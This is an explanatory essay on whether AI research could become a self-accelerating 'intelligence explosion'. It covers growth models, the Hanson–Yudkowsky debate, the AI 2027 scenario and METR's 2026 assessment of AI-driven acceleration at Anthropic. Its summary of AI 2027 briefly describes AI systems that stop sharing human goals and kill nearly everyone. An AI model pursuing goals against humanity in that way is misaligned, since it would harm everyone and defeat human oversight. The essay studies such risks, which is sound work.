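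Hanson's argument begins with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are good for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated a mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968, many years before most people had seen any of them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

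He also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. A lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks out or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The reply is fair, because a better AI could also be better at AI research, whereas a better computer mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers more intelligent.

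### What deep learning has shown

The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares predictions from the debate with later events and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. One dispute was about Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as a huge set of logical statements. Another was about whether AI developers would settle on one basic design, as they since have with the transformer, a type of neural network.

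| Subject | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Almost no chance of success | Promising | Networks that learn from data far surpassed it |
| What comes first | AI | Simulated brains, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| Sharing between AI systems | Difficult, because designs differ | Easier as designs become standard | Developers reuse each other's methods and trained networks |
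| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | Very important | Progress has depended on enormous increases |
| Insights still needed | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Many, most of them small | Mostly many small ones, though the count is debatable |

Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that could be unusually large because it ran on graphics chips. From then until 2020, according to the review, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months. A much more efficient program may still be possible, but nobody has found it, and a small team in a basement can't afford the present method.

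The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, as Yudkowsky often notes, but DeepMind first trained its program for the more complicated game StarCraft II on human data. Language models depend on a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is essential. More recently, models have improved greatly by practising on problems with answers that a computer can check. In a passage quoted on Noah Smith's economics blog, Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that in such fields AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view, but these models learned from human writing first.

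Hanson's expectation of many specialised systems has also held up less well than his views on sharing. Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to replace a person in a field such as biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. The leading language models are broad in roughly this way, since a single network can both write programs and answer legal questions.

So far, the result is somewhere between the two positions. Computing has been too expensive for a small group working in a basement to compete, and shared methods have kept any one developer from getting years ahead. But only a few companies can afford the largest models, and they could keep their best methods secret. More importantly, people have done most of the research during this period, while Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once machines did it. The period is therefore better evidence of how AI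 reaches that point than of how quickly it would advance afterwards.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the whole economy rather than one machine. They expect three stages:

- **An intelligence explosion:** AI systems together do far more intellectual work than all human researchers.
- **A technology explosion:** This work speeds up science and engineering, perhaps enough for a hundred years of progress in ten.
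- **An industrial explosion:** AI and robots replace most skilled human labour, so factories can build more robots and more factories without waiting for workers.

By one estimate, running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year, so AI research effort would far exceed it soon after catching up.

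A century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year. This figure allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and a shortage of equipment. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold every year. Over ten years it would grow by a factor of 5^10, or about ten million, which is roughly a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement.

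The conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not start a self-sustaining loop of software improvements. The "century in a decade" therefore does not require runaway self-improvement, though it still requires AI to match human researchers at nearly all intellectual work.

The weakest figure is the extra factor of ten for experiments and equipment, which is an assumption. More thinking cannot shorten a trial that has to run for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance enormously even if medicine did not. However, a century of progress in mathematics would not feel like the century that produced antibiotics and jet aircraft. Their better reply is that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most useful experiments and analysing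 the results. That would help in many fields, but nobody knows by how much.

A century of 3% growth multiplies output about 19 times. If output kept pace with technology and grew that much in ten years, it would grow 34% a year, doubling roughly every 2.3 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could eventually double in months, and they mention doubling times of days or weeks as a possibility at the peak, because some living things reproduce that fast. But they expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. The industrial explosion could therefore still be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

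Institutions that can't speed up would struggle with such a pace. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

### The year-long takeoff in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes a much faster intelligence explosion inside one company. Lifland explained how it works to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). By early 2026 in the story, AI has made software research 1.5 times faster at the fictional leading company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 it can do nearly all the company's programming. Each generation of AI then speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence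 arrives about a year after programming is automated. An industrial explosion follows in 2028. In the ending that the writers considered more likely, AI systems that no longer share human goals kill nearly everyone in 2030.

This takeoff is short but mostly continuous, since several intermediate systems come between the automated programmer and the superintelligence. It is also concentrated in very few places. After stealing OpenBrain's model, China is only a few months behind OpenBrain, and hardly anyone else matters. The theft is an extreme case of the leaks on Hanson's list, and it narrows the lead as he would have expected.

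Readers can easily mistake a detailed story for a precise forecast. Lifland told Filan that the group's separate takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the writers' reasoning. Changing the story's takeoff speed would have required a lot of rewriting. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the writers have since moved their dates for automated programming later.

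Lifland himself also expects a slower takeoff than the story depicts. His median for the time from fully automated programming to superintelligence is now two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it will take more than ten. His median dates for the two milestones are around four years apart, rather than two, because both steps have a small chance of taking decades. Together, these chances push the median date for superintelligence further back than the typical gap would.

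He also counts a machine as superintelligent only when its lead over the best human is twice as large as the best human's lead over the median human, at essentially every intellectual task. A forecaster who measured takeoff only until AI first beat the top experts would report a shorter takeoff, even if they predicted the same events.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, and its use of "normal" does not imply that AI is unimportant. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they reject both utopian and dystopian visions because these tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

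Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into three stages, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal work. Building a better language model is *invention*. Using the model to make a legal research tool is *innovation*. Persuading law firms to adopt that tool is *diffusion*, which is usually the slowest stage because people must change their habits, organisations and rules. Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a benchmark measures progress in methods and is a poor guide to usefulness at work.

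This is good evidence against expecting economic output to jump as soon as a capable model appears, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. An AI company can start using a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, without persuading hospitals or law firms to adopt it. Yudkowsky agrees that institutions will be slow to adopt AI, which is one reason he expects the economy to look ordinary until the end. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks a superintelligence would not need anyone to adopt it.

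Critics have also questioned the name "normal technology". The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks what would be normal about machines gradually learning to replace people in much of their intellectual work, even if this took decades. When machines replaced muscle power, people could move to intellectual work, but it isn't clear what work they would move to next. This is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't address the argument about speed, because a change larger than the Industrial Revolution could still give people decades to respond.

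Slow diffusion would not make AI's effects easy to foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, had not materialised. They think such effects depend on how people and technology interact, and so can't be deduced from what the technology can do.

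### Is the explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

In November 2026, Smith argued on Noahpinion that the debate about an intelligence explosion may not matter much for policy. He reasons that if some level of ability would set off an explosion, developers will eventually reach it. Halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. He also doesn't think AI safety research could keep up once an explosion began.

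He also argues that steady progress is already drastic enough. Within about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, yet people do not call this an explosion. If that pace continues, he expects machines to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

Smith doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Businesses tend to ignore a technology until it is good enough to be worth buying, then adopt it quickly. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, in which each new use brought a rapid but brief local gain. He calls these gains "little local Singularities". If AI follows the same pattern, an industry might change very little for years and then a great deal in one or two, even though the models had been improving steadily throughout.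 The economy as a whole could still grow fairly smoothly if industries reached this point at different times.

Smith is right that a world without an explosion could still change very quickly. His claim that the debate matters little is less convincing, because his own argument depends on its outcome. He thinks slowing AI down might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, but would be almost useless if an explosion is coming. A government deciding whether to slow AI down would therefore need to know which to expect. A short delay might also be worth more than he allows. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, a slowdown of a few months gives the company time to switch to a safer way of building its systems, although the writers admit this outcome also takes a good deal of luck.

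## Can AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

Steady progress becomes an intelligence explosion only if each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Economists study this possibility with a model they first used for human inventors. Because intelligence is hard to measure, they track the efficiency of AI software instead. The model's result depends mainly on one ratio, the *returns to research*.

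### The growth model

The basic equation is:

growth rate of S = c × E^a × S^(−b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is software efficiency. It doubles when the same computers can do twice as much AI work of the same quality.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate.
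- b measures how much harder ideas become to find. If b is 1, every doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve.
- c is a constant.

As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on S. Suppose a company's computers can run 100,000 AI researchers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run 200,000. E therefore rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

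growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

The returns to research, r, equal a/b. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, and growth speeds up. This growth is hyperbolic, so the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

In this model, the explosion that Good thought certain happens only if r is above 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and most of his co-authors are at universities. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computers.

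In the table, b is 1 and the first doubling of S takes three months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until S is 32 times higher | About 1,000 times | About a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 12 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 1 | 15 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 months | 5 years | 25 years |

At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 3 months, the next 2.6, the next 2.3, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take about 23 months in total.

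The ratio determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and growth reaches infinity in the formula after about 45 months. That time also depends on the length of the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency has been tripling every year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months. A first doubling of three months therefore assumes that the new AI researchers have already made progress about two and a half times faster.

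### What would stop the process first?

No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must stop holding before month 23. The earliest obstacle may be the time it takes to train a new model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, point out that training a system from scratch takes months. At r = 1.2, the ninth doubling would begin about fifteen and a half months after the start, when the software was 256 times more efficient, and would take slightly less than one month. From then on, the doublings could keep getting shorter only if companies also shortened their training runs or found improvements that did not require a new run.

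Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could get faster as the research advances. A company that halves the computation needed for a given model can train that model in half the time. But it gives up the better model it could have trained in the original time, so it has to choose between faster cycles and larger gains per cycle.

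There is also a limit to how efficient software can become. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have become thousands of times more efficient, and nobody knows how much further they can improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore treat the distance to this limit as a separate quantity in their model, alongside the initial speed-up, the diminishing returns to having many researchers work in parallel, and r.

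If the limit were a thousandfold improvement, reaching it would take about ten doublings. Ignoring any slowdown near the limit, these would take 17 months at r = 1.2 and five years at r = 0.8, so a process that fades can still change a great deal first. The difference in timing is large for anyone preparing for the result, but much smaller than the difference between growing to infinity and fading out.

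### Estimating r from human research

Researchers can estimate r from past progress, when people did the work. If progress stays steady while effort keeps growing, the additional effort must be just enough to offset the increasing difficulty. This means that a times the growth rate of effort (E) equals b times the growth rate of efficiency (S), so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1.

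Computer chips show why falling research productivity does not settle the question. The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). Research effort doubled only about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r for chips was roughly 5, far above 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. Chip progress did not explode, because people did the research and more transistors did not automatically produce more engineers.

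Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that a recent analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas finds that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, since a larger b means a smaller r. It doesn't rule one out, because b can be positive while r is above 1, as in the first row of the table.

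Whether each unit of progress takes more resources than the last also depends on the unit. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. If the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use is right, every doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Each point therefore takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before, even if research has not become harder. Walsh's warning about scales applies here too.

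Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the returns. They conclude from data on how quickly research has improved AI algorithms that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, their argument concerns future systems that can handle the whole development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing new models. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so the papers are not independent evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also think r could be above 1, but they call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

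Estimates based on human researchers may not apply to AI researchers. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* argues that American research productivity fell partly because the profession expanded and took in less able people, and estimates that this lowered average ability by 37% to 53%. If this is right, effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and the true r was higher than a headcount suggests. A company that copies its best AI researcher would not have this problem, but the copies might all have the same ideas, which would lower a.

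### Can more thinking replace more computers?

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking. These experiments usually involve training models and comparing the results, which takes a great deal of computing power. If better software gave a company a million more automated researchers but no more computers, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu add this problem to the growth model. In their version, research effort combines labour, whether human or AI, with computing power for experiments. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ (sigma), the same kind of measure that Nordhaus used for the whole economy. The next table shows an imaginary laboratory that gives both inputs equal weight. It keeps its computers and multiplies its labour:

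| σ | Research effort with 50 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 266 | 250,500 |

Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. At σ = 0.5, this would not double research effort in the imaginary laboratory, and neither would any amount of further labour.

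The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only the part of research effort that comes from labour counts, so with equal weights r would have to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can keep speeding up only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, partly because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

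They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by looking at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace people with computers, they should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. In the basic version of the estimate, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

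The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that as the leading models grow, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

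A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times more of it per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace people with computers, and σ is 2. Now suppose its largest model has also become a hundred times bigger. A full-size experiment then costs ten times more relative to wages, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before. It seems unable to do without these experiments, and σ is 0.

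We cannot tell from the data which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments that each company could run constant over time, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, by Epoch AI, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

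The first estimate, 2.58, is also less secure than it looks. It stayed above 1 when Whitfill and Wu dropped the 2024 data, used only DeepMind or started in 2020, but it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others. In their own model, however, an explosion is plausible at 2.58 and implausible at 0.89.

The underlying disagreement is about what researchers need to test an idea. If they need a model of a certain ability, better algorithms reduce the compute each test takes, as Eth and Davidson expect. But if they need a run as large as the newest model's, better algorithms don't allow more tests, because the newest model benefits just as much and each test must still match its size. Researchers could instead run smaller experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were informative enough, they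 could run a thousand with the compute for one full-size run. But that gain would come only once, so for research to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, try to avoid the argument about σ by measuring the whole loop as it works today. They multiply three numbers:

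- the returns to research, r
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power have all roughly tripled each year. The third number comes from the ECI, where tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For progress to keep its pace without more staff or computers, a seven-point gain has to triple research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two models from the AI company Anthropic, are one point apart.

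They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop is not yet strong enough. At 15% per point, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

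Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. They consider the survey answers very likely exaggerated, and total research effort rises by less than the speedup in people's work because experiments also need computing power. But they think the effect of each point is growing, which an average over 16 points could hide. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

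The result is also very sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, some for the main stage of training and some for the entire development process. Putting each into their formula, and still assuming that research effort triples every year, gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
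|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the observed 9% would already be enough. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems writing code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower r, unless progress had sped up to match. The middle estimates reasonably support the finding that the loop is too weak, but changing one input can reverse it.

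The writer and futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures Cunningham and colleagues use imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. If each point of capability is becoming more useful for research, developers might close the smaller gap within a few generations of models, but the larger one could require a breakthrough.

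### When people still do part of the work

The simple growth model assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the tasks that only people can do may hold back the rest of the research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the effect of AI on any research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

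*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between technology that makes AI more efficient at the tasks it already does and technology that reduces the share of tasks that require people. The second may matter more when every task is necessary. For example, if people had to do a twentieth of the work instead of a tenth, Thorstad's limit on the speed-up would rise from tenfold to twentyfold. This model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human labour but not whether a shortage of computers would stop an explosion.

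Early evidence suggests that today's AI agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive. In a later article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with solving harder ones.

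Patel expects agents to do better because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, he argues, researchers can check their results and make many easy discoveries by persisting. This is a good reason to expect progress on problems with a clear score, such as making a training run cheaper. It is a weaker reason to expect progress in turning a trained network into a useful general product. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the best researchers make many methods work together without damaging the model's other abilities, and that over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

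If AI is much better at some parts of AI research than others, the result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each responsible for half the cost. If AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress might seem explosive while the first process was getting cheaper, then stall because the second still cost as much as before.

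An acceleration could also be narrow. Machines might become far better at improving algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, without improving as fast at work that is harder to check. This resembles Chalmers's distinction between an ability that amplifies itself and the abilities that people care about. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one, but they add that a narrow system might discover something that helps in every area, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

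### More chips and more money

Even excellent algorithms may need larger training runs to be useful. In work that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and others found that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. An extreme version of this would be:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. If both start at 1, raising A to 1,000 does not increase capability while T stays at 1. Raising T to 10 as well increases capability to 100. If AI progress works this way, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms and then have to wait years for computers large enough to benefit from them.

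Developers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they were looking for them. Companies that expect to have three times as much computing power next year have little reason to perfect methods for small runs, but researchers with a fixed supply of computers would have a strong reason to do so, and might succeed. Past data cannot show how well they would do, because the leading companies have never had to work with a fixed supply for long.

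The supply of computers need not stay fixed either. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data that improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop can combine with the loop between AI and research. Neither has to sustain an acceleration alone, because in the simplest case their strengths add up. With r at 1, a gain of 9% per ECI point gives the research loop a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loop would have to supply the other 0.44 to reach 1.

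Economic loops are slower, since companies have to build data centres and chip factories. Companies can also face political opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If each step takes a larger share of the world's income than the last, companies could eventually run out of money to invest. An acceleration that depended on these loops would therefore probably take years rather than months, though it could spread further through the economy than one confined to software.

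### Why fast progress does not settle it

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop, so r cannot be inferred from the speed of recent progress alone. Suppose one process has r = 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, while another has r = 1.2 and a first doubling of a year. The first becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 20 months, while the second takes almost six years. For most of that time, an observer would probably mistake the first process for the self-sustaining one. Delays between discovering an improvement and using it in research can also hide an acceleration that has already begun.

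For the same reason, researchers cannot determine r from a measured speed-up inside one company unless they can separate the contribution of AI from that of extra computers. *Iron Makes Iron* reports one such speed-up, a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, from a METR study.

Better data would help more than better equations. One of the main unknowns in the calculation is the share of AI companies' research budgets that pays for AI systems doing research, and the companies have published almost nothing about it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, which would directly measure how well labour and computing power substitute for each other. They recognise that this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make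 with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

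## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

METR obtained much of this missing data in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let it study the company's internal records for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's own AI was probably the main cause. Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the important evidence before publication.

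### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026 and describes work done from 12 August to 29 October. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of evidence at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and staff numbers, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

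METR did not expect to find much acceleration. Research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing amounts of computing power, so speeding it up markedly would probably require some other input to grow very fast.

The main public evidence METR found comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered non-public evidence, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

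METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, since Anthropic was already using more computing power every year before October 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

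AI's own contribution is therefore somewhat less than a doubling. If progress used to run at a speed of 1 and now runs at 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the speed would be about 1.18, so AI makes progress roughly 1.6 times as fast.

AI helps mostly as an assistant. One Anthropic researcher told METR that teams had found very promising directions only because people could hand Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR saw some signs, though, that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

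METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power, including the power used for experiments, would stop progress in the next twelve months. This matters for whether more thinking can replace more computers, on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagreed. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned new details, and it has little confidence in its present view.

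### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, but it acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal.

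McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a real trade-off, but the company choosing the redactions was also about to sell shares to the public.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In November, METR found that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written either. However, even if METR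 is independent, outsiders can't tell whether it interpreted the hidden data correctly, and METR says that much of that data had several plausible interpretations.

### Do the scores show a real acceleration?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Ord estimates that without this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, scores might have risen by 10 points a year in the past and by 19 in the past year. If 5 of those 19 points came from one unusually large run, ordinary progress supplied the other 14, which is 1.4 times the earlier rate.

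According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left visible. This is true, but outsiders can't examine the rest. The newer models offer a better answer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Thezvi argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. However, three models from about four months are a short record, and Ord's 1.4 is within the range that METR considered possible.

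Scores can also rise faster than ability if developers train their models on tasks that closely resemble the tests. Once models have solved nearly everything in the older benchmarks, the slope of an index depends on a few newer ones. METR repeated its analysis with different benchmarks and statistical methods, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed a roughly twofold speed-up, so one bad benchmark is unlikely to explain it.

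All the benchmarks may share the same bias, which repeating the analysis would not correct. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Performance on messier work might have improved much less. METR also thinks that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger than it is. But the index seems to have missed a large improvement in mathematics, where METR notes that scores have not accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

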